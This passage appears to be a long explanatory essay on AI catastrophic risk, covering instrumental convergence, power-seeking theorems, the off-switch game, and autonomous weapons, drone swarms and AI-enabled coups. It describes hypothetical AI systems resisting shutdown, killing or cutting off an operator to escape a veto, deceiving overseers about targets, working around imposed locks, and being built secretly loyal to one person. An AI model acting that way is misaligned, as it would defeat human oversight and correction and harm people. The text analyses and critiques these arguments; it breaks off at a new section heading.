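Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that it does not make any of them easy to build. A superintelligence that cares about people is therefore as possible as one that counts grains of sand. Bostrom thought that one with a simple goal like counting sand would probably be technically easier to build. That was a natural guess in 2012, when one could still imagine a programmer writing the goal directly into the code. It is less obviously right about systems that learn from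 an enormous quantity of human writing, which are not a random sample of possible minds. But a machine can know everything about what people value without being motivated by it, so learning from human writing does not ensure that it will care about people.

The thesis means that nobody can assume a machine will be kind just because it is intelligent. It doesn't give a probability that the machine will be dangerous, so that probability has to come from the rest of the argument.

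### Means that suit almost any goal

Omohundro gave his 2008 lecture after a talk by Ron Arkin on the ethics of military robots. Arkin had suggested that some in the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told them that a chess machine could be dangerous too.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It could also use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist being taught draughts as well, since it would then play less chess. The robot would have these reasons even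 if it didn't fear death or enjoy money. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew apparently follows the logic easily. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls adults in his audiences standing up and screaming at him about it.

Bostrom coined the usual name, instrumental convergence, for the idea that very different final goals call for the same means. The five means he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Modest goals do not obviously prevent a machine from pursuing these means. A machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then go on acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would make success very slightly more certain, and if nothing else mattered to the machine, it would have no reason to stop.

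Bostrom attaches more conditions to the thesis than people usually repeat. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. A machine might change its own goals so that others would trust it and make deals with it. It might not gather resources if it lacked the technology to do so easily, or if equally powerful rivals already held them. His most alarming conclusions therefore concern a single superintelligence without serious opposition. Such a machine might cooperate with people while that served its goal and turn on them once it no longer did, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

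Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for many years, thinks this line of thought attributes human nature to machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals because rank was useful to them, and that intelligence does not produce it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports a related view, that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to protect itself. The paper responds with a remark by Russell, one of its four authors, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, meaning that a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever it needs to stay on to finish its task.

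LeCun and Zador are right that a machine need not have a lust for power, and they agree with Bostrom that intelligence is separate from motive. But the convergence argument does not depend on a lust for power, which is why Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of goals do it because it saves them trouble. A machine might disable its off switch for the same kind of reason. LeCun's objection is therefore weak against the chess robot, though it is a good one against the films, where the machine has something like ambition. He also argues that engineers will build safety rules into a machine's objectives, but how well that works depends on whether they can think of the right rules.

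### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* quotes the organisers' report of his talk. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower he used to send his orders. Hamilton later said he had been describing a thought experiment.

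None of this happened. After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that it had, and no information about who devised the thought experiment. Hamilton insisted that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence about real drones, but some arithmetic can show whether he was right that the outcome was plausible.

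Suppose that a strike scores 10, a vetoed strike scores 0, and the operator vetoes 30 percent of strikes at random. A drone that obeys earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 points per target on average. A drone that escapes the veto earns 10. Now add a penalty of 50 points for killing the operator:

| What the drone does | Points from 1 target | Points from 100 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 700 |
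| Kills the operator, no penalty | 10 | 1,000 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 50 | −40 | 950 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 10 | 1,000 |

The penalty does not cover attacking the tower, or any other way of escaping the veto that the designers did not think of. They could also penalise attacking the tower, jamming the radio, or flying out of signal range, but each rule would block only one route, and the system could still earn the 3-point reward by finding another.

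The penalty does not reliably protect even the operator. The drone incurs it only once but gains 3 points on every later target, so killing him raises its total score if at least seventeen targets follow. A designer who tested the drone on one target at a time would never see it attack the operator.

A better fix would give points only for strikes that the operator has approved, so the drone would gain nothing by killing him. However, it would then have a reason to deceive him. By making every target look more threatening than it was, the drone could raise his approval rate from 70 to 100 percent and collect its 10 points that way.

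The War Zone asked why anyone would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when software could prevent such attacks, for example by blocking the drone from firing inside certain areas, or when a separate kill switch could disable its weapons. Hamilton's account also doesn't explain how destroying the tower would help the drone, since in that account the human gave the final "go" as well as the "no go". Without the tower, the drone could not get permission to attack. Destroying the tower would help only if the human were "on the loop", meaning the drone attacks unless someone stops it, or if the drone could change its software.

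This answer seems good enough for today's drones, because a lock on the weapon works whatever the scoring rule is. Omohundro's reply concerns much more capable machines. He argued in his lecture that a truly intelligent machine would treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. If its designers forbade it to rewrite its own code, for instance, it might build another program to do the forbidden work. Whether a lock holds would then depend on whether the people who designed it are better at blocking the machine than the machine is at finding ways around them.

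### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The drone's scoring rule might just be a bad one. The general argument depends on whether most goals, or only a few badly chosen ones, would give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this question with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle the dispute between those who expect intelligent machines to seek power and skeptics such as LeCun and Zador, who suspect the first group of treating machines as people.

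As a simplified example, suppose a machine can end up in any of ten outcomes. If it lets people shut it down, the outcome is being off. If it stays on, it can choose among the other nine. An unknown goal can be represented by ranking the ten outcomes at random. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so for 90 percent of random goals the machine has to stay on to reach the best outcome, even though none of those goals explicitly includes survival.

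The real theorem covers much more complicated environments but uses similar counting. If shutdown is best for a given goal, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of some other lasting outcome produces a goal for which staying on is best. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and more than one when staying on can lead to several outcomes. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the player steps into a ghost, the game ends in a single state, but a player who survives can reach thousands of others. So for most ways of scoring the game, including ways unrelated to its real score, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

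Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state *s* is:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over goals *R*, of [V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the machine can get for goal *R* starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which the machine cannot influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. The power is 2/3 if the machine can choose between two permanent outcomes, and 9/10 if it can choose among nine.

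The argument depends on patience, because a machine that cares only about its next reward has no general reason to keep its options open. The result about shutdown applies to machines that make perfect decisions in a finite world and maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Real systems are rarely perfect at anything complicated and seldom see the whole situation. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such systems, but they haven't proved it.

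Even in the model, gaining power is not always the best move. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is best for two thirds of random goals. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a position that is much better for a few goals can have more power than one that is slightly better for most.

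The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems fall well short of establishing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues partly agree. "Most goals" in their theorem means most goals when every way of reshuffling the rewards counts equally, but engineers do not choose goals at random. If they can reliably make a machine rank shutdown first when someone orders it, the nine other outcomes are irrelevant. Power in the formula means having options, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when a machine that seeks options for itself would take them away from anyone else.

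On the choice of goals, they reply that it may be hard to write a reward that avoids the problem, even for a designer who is trying. That is plausible, and the drone's penalties are an example of how it might happen, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem shows something narrower but still useful, which is that a machine doesn't need human instincts to have a reason to avoid shutdown.

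J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, tests Bostrom's list more directly in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that a perfectly rational machine with desires drawn at random would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general leaning towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the thesis gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

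In the example with ten outcomes, a machine with a random goal has a 90 percent chance of preferring to stay on, because nine of the outcomes require it. If one of those nine is conquering the world, the machine has only a 10 percent chance of preferring that outcome. A preference for staying on may therefore be weak evidence that a machine would take over, and a further argument is needed to show that it would.

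Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that conquest could be a step toward most other outcomes, rather than one outcome among many, because a machine that controlled everything might be able to bring about whichever outcome it preferred without interruption. This is convincing if the machine can conquer easily and safely. If conquest is difficult or might fail, many goals are easier to reach by cooperating or by doing something nobody minds. The argument's strength therefore depends heavily on how large an advantage the machine has. Two of the three tendencies Gallow identifies are still a problem, because a machine that protects its present desires and its future choices will have reason to resist correction.

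### A machine with a reason to accept correction

Russell's answer in *Human Compatible* is to build machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already modeled this idea as a simple game between a robot and a human.

A robot is considering an action but does not know whether it would help or harm the human. The robot can act at once, ignoring or disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +40 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −60. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 on average. If the human reliably allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, waiting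 is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24 on average, so the robot gains 24 by leaving its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human always chooses well, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human knows something that the robot does not, and the robot can learn it from whether the human switches it off.

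The same idea would have saved Hamilton's imaginary operator. Suppose he vetoes 30 percent of strikes because he has good reason to spare those targets, and the drone loses 20 points for striking one. Escaping the veto now earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point per target, while obeying still earns 7. The designers don't need to list the tower, the radio and everything else the drone might attack, since attacking any of them to escape the veto would lower its score.

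A robot has less reason to defer to people who make mistakes. In the first example, deferring is worthwhile as long as the human is right more than half the time. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that its action is good, going ahead is worth 35 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 38. The robot then does better to ignore the human if she makes the wrong call more than about 7 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which plainly should not let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might consider its overseers similarly unreliable, and on many subjects it would be right.

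Designers cannot fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is safe to switch off but not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows as the machine has more actions to choose from, so a deferential machine would lose the most usefulness in complicated work. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had others, it might disable the switch, study what people want in some other way, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. The robot's choice still depends on what it believes and how far it can trust the human.

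A more serious limit is that the robot in the game already wants what is best for the human and is only unsure what that is. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could be equally unsure about human preferences, but it would have no reason to ask. So the game answers Russell's worry about fixed objectives much better than it answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that anyone can install a chosen goal in the first place. It does give designers a target. Soares and others had earlier proposed, in 2015, adjusting a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this leaves the machine at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas a machine that is unsure what is best for the human has something to gain by deferring.

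### Obstacles, bystanders and bad orders

A machine with the wrong goal could harm people because they are in its way, because it ignores them, or because it does exactly what somebody told it to do.

The first kind of harm is deliberate, and it requires the machine to understand that people can interfere with it. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot kills the roboticist because he keeps trying to unplug it. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might threaten a superintelligence's plans. This scenario is closest to the popular idea of a robot revolution, and it depends on nearly every step of the argument.

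In the second case, the machine harms people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. As Turner and colleagues retell it, the machine might turn the whole planet into computing equipment, along with everyone on it. Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, who are mostly concerned with other things. This kind of harm does not require the machine to treat people as a threat, so promising never to resist it would not protect them. But harm on this scale does require the machine to have vast resources.

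A weapon needs far less than superintelligence to cause harm by following a bad order literally. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon ordered to reduce the enemy's presence, which it measures by the amount of gunfire it hears. It begins to attack anything loud, including building sites and fireworks. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "proxy gaming", which means pursuing a flawed measure to an extreme. The weapon has no plans and does not resist anyone, and it might have only as much intelligence as its microphones and targeting software require. An operator who noticed the problem in time could switch it off within a minute.

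Colijn and Podar's other examples include an autonomous unit ordered to "defend at all costs". When the fighting dies down, its commanders recall it, but it keeps fighting because the recall conflicts with its objective. This would not quite be a machine revolt, since people gave it the bad order that led it to disobey. Hamilton's drone was also pursuing a goal set by people. Colijn and Podar conclude that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons, but invented cases cannot establish that. To disobey a recall for the sake of its mission, a weapon would have to represent both and work out that obeying the recall would prevent it from completing the mission. A weapon that only matches camera images with stored pictures cannot do this. A weapon could attack fireworks without any such reasoning.

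## How weapons that obey orders could cause a catastrophe

A weapon that only compares camera images with stored pictures will never plan a revolt, but it will also never refuse an order, however many people the order would kill. Some writers think this obedience alone puts autonomous weapons among the catastrophic risks. The danger then depends on whether a government, a terrorist group or a would-be dictator wants to do something terrible, as people have in the past.

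### The Future of Life Institute's case

In 2020, some of the people most worried about human extinction thought autonomous weapons were a distraction from superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, tried to persuade them otherwise, giving three reasons in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*.

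FLI began with the idea that governing these weapons would be practice for governing AGI. Any agreement about AGI would have to bind rival governments, their armed forces and large companies, each afraid of falling behind, and autonomous weapons already put them in that position. FLI expected this case to be comparatively easy, since most AI researchers oppose an arms race in such weapons and few manufacturers were yet making money from the kinds a treaty might ban. A critic in the comments doubted that anyone had learned much about AGI from the Ottawa Treaty's ban on landmines, which are arguably crude autonomous weapons. The essay's author replied that the convention on biological weapons was a better comparison. But governments still have not agreed even on a definition of autonomous weapons, so governing them has been harder than FLI expected. This reason for governing them would also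 hold if they could never kill more than a few hundred people, so it doesn't show that they are a catastrophic risk themselves.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claims that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, which it defines as weapons that let one person cause many deaths with very little support, and in particular without an army to command. With rifles, tanks and aircraft, deaths grow roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. Remotely piloted drones have a similar limit, since they need pilots. If drones find and attack people by themselves, the limit becomes the number of drones that someone can buy. Stuart Russell, who has campaigned with FLI, made a similar point to Breaking Defense (2019). He said that a new M1A2, a crewed American tank, cost around 9 million dollars, and that there were far cheaper ways to kill everyone in a city. He objected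 to full autonomy because it creates "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

FLI roughly estimates the cost of a drone attack by assuming that mass production brings the price of a small armed drone down to 100 dollars, that half of the drones kill their target, and that delivery doubles the cost. Each death would then cost 100 ÷ 0.5 × 2 = 400 dollars, and 100,000 deaths would cost 40 million dollars. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions for development, and FLI cites an estimate that one 100-kiloton warhead would kill about 200,000 people in San Francisco. On these figures, killing with a swarm would cost roughly as much as killing with a nuclear weapon, without the expensive development programme. But the drone figures are guesses about the near future, and FLI gives no evidence for the 50 percent success rate.

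Autonomous weapons can also be more selective than nuclear ones, and FLI thinks this makes them more dangerous. A careful army could program them to spare children and the wounded, but a leader who would hesitate to destroy a city might be willing to kill one ethnic group in it, especially if the buildings and factories survived for his own side to use.

Finally, FLI argues that autonomous weapons make wars more likely to start or spread without anyone intending it, perhaps as far as nuclear war.

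### When a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he finds that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ from ordinary ones in that they can do much more harm, the harm is harder to justify morally, and they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. He then applies these three tests to armed swarms whose drones both move and choose targets by themselves.

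Such swarms fail the test of unusual means, since they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. In Kallenborn's view, they pass the test of harm because their size has no fixed limit, so a large enough swarm could exceed any casualty threshold. They pass the moral test because current software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. It would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow, then work out whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer, and whether a soldier is too badly wounded to be a lawful target.

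The harm a swarm could do is not enough by itself to make it a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn's example is a swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, but 10,000 ordinary bombers would also pass any threshold of harm, and nobody calls a bomber a weapon of mass destruction for that reason. The more important difference, which FLI emphasises, is that a swarm needs so few people. Kallenborn mentions the shortage of people only to explain why very large swarms would probably be autonomous, since a swarm of 100,000 drones could hardly have an operator for each one that attacks.

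Kallenborn thinks swarms cannot tell people apart and FLI fears that they can, but they are talking about different abilities. Software may recognise a face or a style of clothing long before it can judge whether killing someone is lawful. A swarm might therefore be fairly good at persecuting a minority even if it is very bad at obeying the laws of war.

Calling a weapon a "weapon of mass destruction" has practical consequences. International treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and outer space without defining them. The label may also affect what the public will support. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 percent of respondents supported US military involvement in Syria's civil war, but 63 percent said they would support it if Syria used chemical weapons on its people.

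Calling a swarm a weapon of mass destruction does not imply that it could kill millions. Ricin is also classed as one, and assassins have used it to kill one person at a time. Kallenborn expects swarms to be less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and a poor deterrent because there are so many ways to defend against them. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of one of his talks, compares them with chemical weapons, biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. All of these can kill a great many people in one place, but none comes close to killing people everywhere.

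There is little evidence of what swarms can do in practice. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn writes that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. The drones were unarmed, and nobody was trying to stop them. Beyond the Horizon, a think tank, notes that small, cheap drones have little energy, computing power or communication equipment, and that researchers test most swarms in simulations or laboratories.

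The closest thing to a combat test was a drone attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Kallenborn counts ten drones in his article and thirteen in his study, while other accounts give 31. Russia claimed to have stopped them all, and a rebel group claimed to have destroyed a $400 million missile launcher. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of the rebels' claim, and he does not count the attack as a true swarm, in which the drones would have coordinated with one another. He dates the first swarm in combat to May 2021, when Israel used one. In *Swarming Drones*, he still calls swarms weapons of mass destruction, but he adds that they are vulnerable to attacks on their information and need a strong industry behind them.

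### What the numbers allow

The need for industry matters more as the number of victims grows. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation estimates the cost of enough drones to kill everyone. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes that each drone kills exactly one person and never fails. He prices a drone at 30 dollars, what an online shop then charged for a small one with a camera. The drones would cost 300 billion dollars, excluding delivery and the cost of overcoming any resistance.

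Turchin thinks no superpower would spend more than about $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price would have to fall to $10 per drone. He expects that it could, because he estimates that making a thousand times as many drones cuts the cost of each by a factor of seven, possibly to about $1.30.

Suppose a drone costs 500 dollars and one in five kills somebody, which is more realistic than a 30-dollar drone that always kills. The price is only an assumption, but one in five is the best success rate that small attack drones in Ukraine achieve without terminal guidance, according to CSIS figures. Each death would then cost 5 × 500 = 2,500 dollars. With guidance, about three in four drones hit, which lowers the cost per death to about 670 dollars if every hit kills one person.

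| Assumptions | Cost per death | Ten million deaths | 8.3 billion deaths (everyone) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turchin: 30 dollars, no failures | $30 | $0.3 billion | $0.25 trillion |
| FLI: 100 dollars, half succeed, delivery doubles the cost | $400 | $4 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| 500 dollars, three in four succeed | $670 | $6.7 billion | $5.5 trillion |
| 500 dollars, one in five succeeds | $2,500 | $25 billion | $21 trillion |

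Killing everyone would cost about 830 times as much as killing ten million people under every set of assumptions, because the calculation uses the same cost for each death. On the most expensive assumptions, killing ten million people would cost 25 billion dollars, which a large military power could afford. Killing everyone would cost 21 trillion dollars, about a fifth of the world's annual output. At that cost per death, Turchin's limit of 100 billion dollars would pay for 40 million deaths, which is a global catastrophe by the usual threshold but would leave more than 99 percent of humanity alive. To kill everyone within that limit, each death would have to cost 12 dollars or less, including the cost of drones that missed.

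Production may be a tighter limit than money. At one death for every five drones, killing ten million people would take 50 million drones, and killing everyone would take more than 41 billion. Turchin cites a forecast that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021. At that rate, factories would make the 50 million in nine months but need about 620 years to make the 41 billion. Even if output doubled every two years, as the forecast assumed, making the 41 billion would take about 16 years.

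The calculation leaves out several things that would make the killing harder. Somebody has to store, maintain and transport the drones, and the victims or their allies may strike back. The cost per death would also rise, because the first victims would be people in the open in cities, and the last would be in bunkers, on remote islands, or anywhere else hard to reach. Turchin thinks this matters less than one might expect, since very few people have good shelters and nobody can live in a basement for more than a few days. But the drones might have to wait days for people to come out, and the small ones he prices can fly for about ten minutes.

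Other omissions make the estimate too high. One drone can kill several people, as the one near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia did. A large war also kills people through hunger and disease, and a calculation based on the price per drone leaves those deaths out. So a war with drones might kill ten million people with far fewer than 50 million drones.

The calculation also leaves out why anyone would want to kill on this scale. Turchin's best answer is an arms race. By his estimate, the Soviet Union built about 100 times as many nuclear weapons as it needed to do unacceptable damage to the United States, because it expected to lose most of them to a first strike and missile defences. Rival drone armies might grow for the same reason. A mistaken command, a hacker or a more advanced AI could then turn them on targets their builders never intended.

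Turchin gives four conditions under which drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk:

1. AGI arrives late compared with progress in manufacturing and in narrower kinds of AI.
2. Drones become very cheap, at less than a dollar each.
3. Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
4. The world's armed forces come to see swarms as a strategic weapon for attack, able to kill civilians.

The first two conditions are hard to meet at the same time. A world whose factories can make billions of armed drones for a dollar each probably has very capable AI, so AGI may soon follow. If forecasts like the one in *AI 2027* are even roughly right, swarms will not be the greater danger for long.

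Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms alone at about 1 percent. He gives no calculation or timeframe, so the figure is best read as "unlikely but possible". He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involves nuclear and biological weapons. He notes that humanity could survive even if drones killed nine people in ten.

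### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

People had already argued publicly about Turchin's third condition, weak defences. In November 2017 FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones identify people by their faces and hunt them down. The drones' manufacturer claims in the film that $25 million worth could wipe out half a city. That sum would be enough to kill 62,500 people at $400 per death, or 10,000 at $2,500. According to Kallenborn, the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

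Paul Scharre, who had helped to shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, responded to the film a month later for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument. He accepted that the technology existed. In passages that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, he rejected four assumptions behind the plot: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

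Russell and three colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018), which is quoted at length in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They pointed out that one small American attack drone, the Switchblade, was already in mass production, and that its owner could easily turn it on civilians. But most weapons can easily be turned on civilians, and this doesn't show that a government would build millions of drones for a massacre. Their better argument is that no government has to plan a massacre. An arms race would make such drones smaller, cheaper and more numerous for ordinary military reasons, and the stockpile would then be available to anyone who wanted to use it for a massacre.

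The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of defence. Scharre listed American efforts to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and said that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. Russell and colleagues asked whether anyone could quickly develop a cheap defence for a wide area. They cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in the Second World War. After nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, they wrote, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5 percent effective. Chicken wire can protect a building covered with it, but not the streets of a whole city. The Blitz figure presumably counts bombers that the defenders stopped, so it leaves out the protection people got from shelters.

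Going indoors might be the best defence. A critic commenting on FLI's essay argued that most people in a city are inside a building or vehicle at any moment, that people would quickly warn each other by phone, and that small drones would soon run out of energy. This is a good objection to the film's scenario, but it is weaker if the drones can land and wait, or if an army attacks the same city every night.

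Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports each side on different points. Drones without terminal guidance have a low hit rate, which suggests that jamming and the difficulty of flying them save many lives. The rate is much higher with guidance, which suggests that even limited autonomy defeats a good deal of the jamming, as Russell and his colleagues would expect, though it does not help a drone get through a net. Pilots picked each target for the drones in these figures, so the hit rates do not test the claim that a few people could launch an almost unlimited number of drones.

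Scharre's case is strongest on terrorists. Russell and colleagues noted that Islamic State had a budget of about 2 billion dollars in 2015. They expected mass-produced drones to cost less than an AK-47 rifle, so the group could probably have bought millions "if they were available on the black market". Somebody would first have to make millions of these drones and lose control of them. The critic of FLI's essay thought this was unrealistic, and that no terrorist group could make even hundreds of thousands by itself. According to Kallenborn, Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month of the battle for Mosul, but that is tiny compared with an attack using hundreds of thousands of drones. Scharre conceded that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. An attack with those could be horrific and still kill far fewer than ten million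 people.

States are more plausible mass killers because they have the factories and the money, and some have been willing to kill large numbers of people. Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute cites the firebombing of Dresden, the Syrian government's chemical attacks and several genocides in Africa.

### Soldiers who never refuse

A ruler who wants absolute power needs enough force to frighten people, which is far less than it would take to kill them all. Until now, he has had to get that force from other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this restrains a government. Soldiers and police come from the population, and if the government harms that population too badly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both restraints. A state with advanced enough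 AI might also predict a protest and shut it down before it had any effect.

The worry predates the current AI boom. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government, and judged AI more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to turn on humanity. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, that the builders of such systems could make them secretly loyal to someone else, and that a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

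In the simplest version, the ruler is already in office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots. They follow his orders with total loyalty, so he can use them to put down any uprising without worrying that soldiers will change sides.

The plotters could also be outside the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begins to use it for personal ends. Such a plot would need only a handful of people, while an ordinary coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might talk or back out. Outsiders might even steal an army by hacking it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack, unlike a bombing raid, can give the attacker control of the enemy's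 forces as well as disable them.

FLI sees a dilemma in programming weapons to refuse unlawful orders. A weapon that can disobey its commander may also disobey when the commander is right, and people may find it hard to correct, but one that cannot disobey removes an existing barrier to atrocities. Russell's deferential robot, which gains by leaving its off switch alone, does not solve this problem, because it is only as safe as the person it defers to. Designers could avoid part of the dilemma by making armed machines wait for approval from several people who do not answer to one another. Then no single person could order a massacre, and the machines would not have to judge what is lawful. The approvers could still conspire, but they would find it harder to keep the plan secret because more people would be involved.

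Weapons could cause a catastrophe without killing people. FLI says in a footnote that very effective non-lethal weapons might make it too easy and cheap for authoritarian governments to subdue their people. The calculations about drones therefore do not limit the danger of a permanent dictatorship, because a ruler would need only enough machines to police his people.

Human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and people carried out the massacres that Kallenborn lists, so a brutal regime with a loyal army may gain little from replacing it with robots. Robots would make more difference in a democracy, where plotters cannot count on the army to follow them, and late in a dictatorship, when soldiers begin to think that the ruler is about to fall.

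Robots also need people to build, charge, repair and update them, and those people could strike or sabotage the machines. That possibility restrains a ruler less than the risk of mutiny would, because a technician who services a drone does not have to shoot into a crowd and may never see one. But the ruler would still depend on many workers unless AI ran the factories and workshops too, which is far beyond what the software in current weapons can do.

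Other armed groups might resist as well. A coup succeeds only if the rest of the armed forces lose or give up, and they may have machines of their own. Governments could preserve this check by giving different services separate control systems, but they would have to do it before anyone was in a position to object. Fear of a coup can also make matters worse, because a president who suspects his rivals will use AI to seize power has a reason to put his own allies in charge of it first.

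It is hardest to show that such a dictatorship would be permanent. Perfectly obedient soldiers protect a ruler against mutiny, but he will still age and die, and his heirs may fight over who commands the machines. Foreign governments may have robot armies too. A dictatorship over one country would be a disaster for its people but would not ruin humanity's prospects. To do that, it would have to spread to most of the world or outlast all its rivals, and the loss of soldiers who can refuse orders does not by itself make either likely.

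## Why many military analysts worry more about malfunction and escalation

An accident with autonomous weapons requires neither a person who wants a massacre nor an AI system with aims of its own. Automated weapons have already killed people by accident, even though the armies using them were trying to prevent it. Many military analysts therefore see ordinary failure as the danger to plan for, and some add that talk of a machine revolt distracts from it. Their case is weakest on scale, because each accident so far has killed between one and a few hundred people. A malfunction could become a global catastrophe only by setting off something much larger, such as a nuclear war.

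### Automated weapons that killed the wrong people

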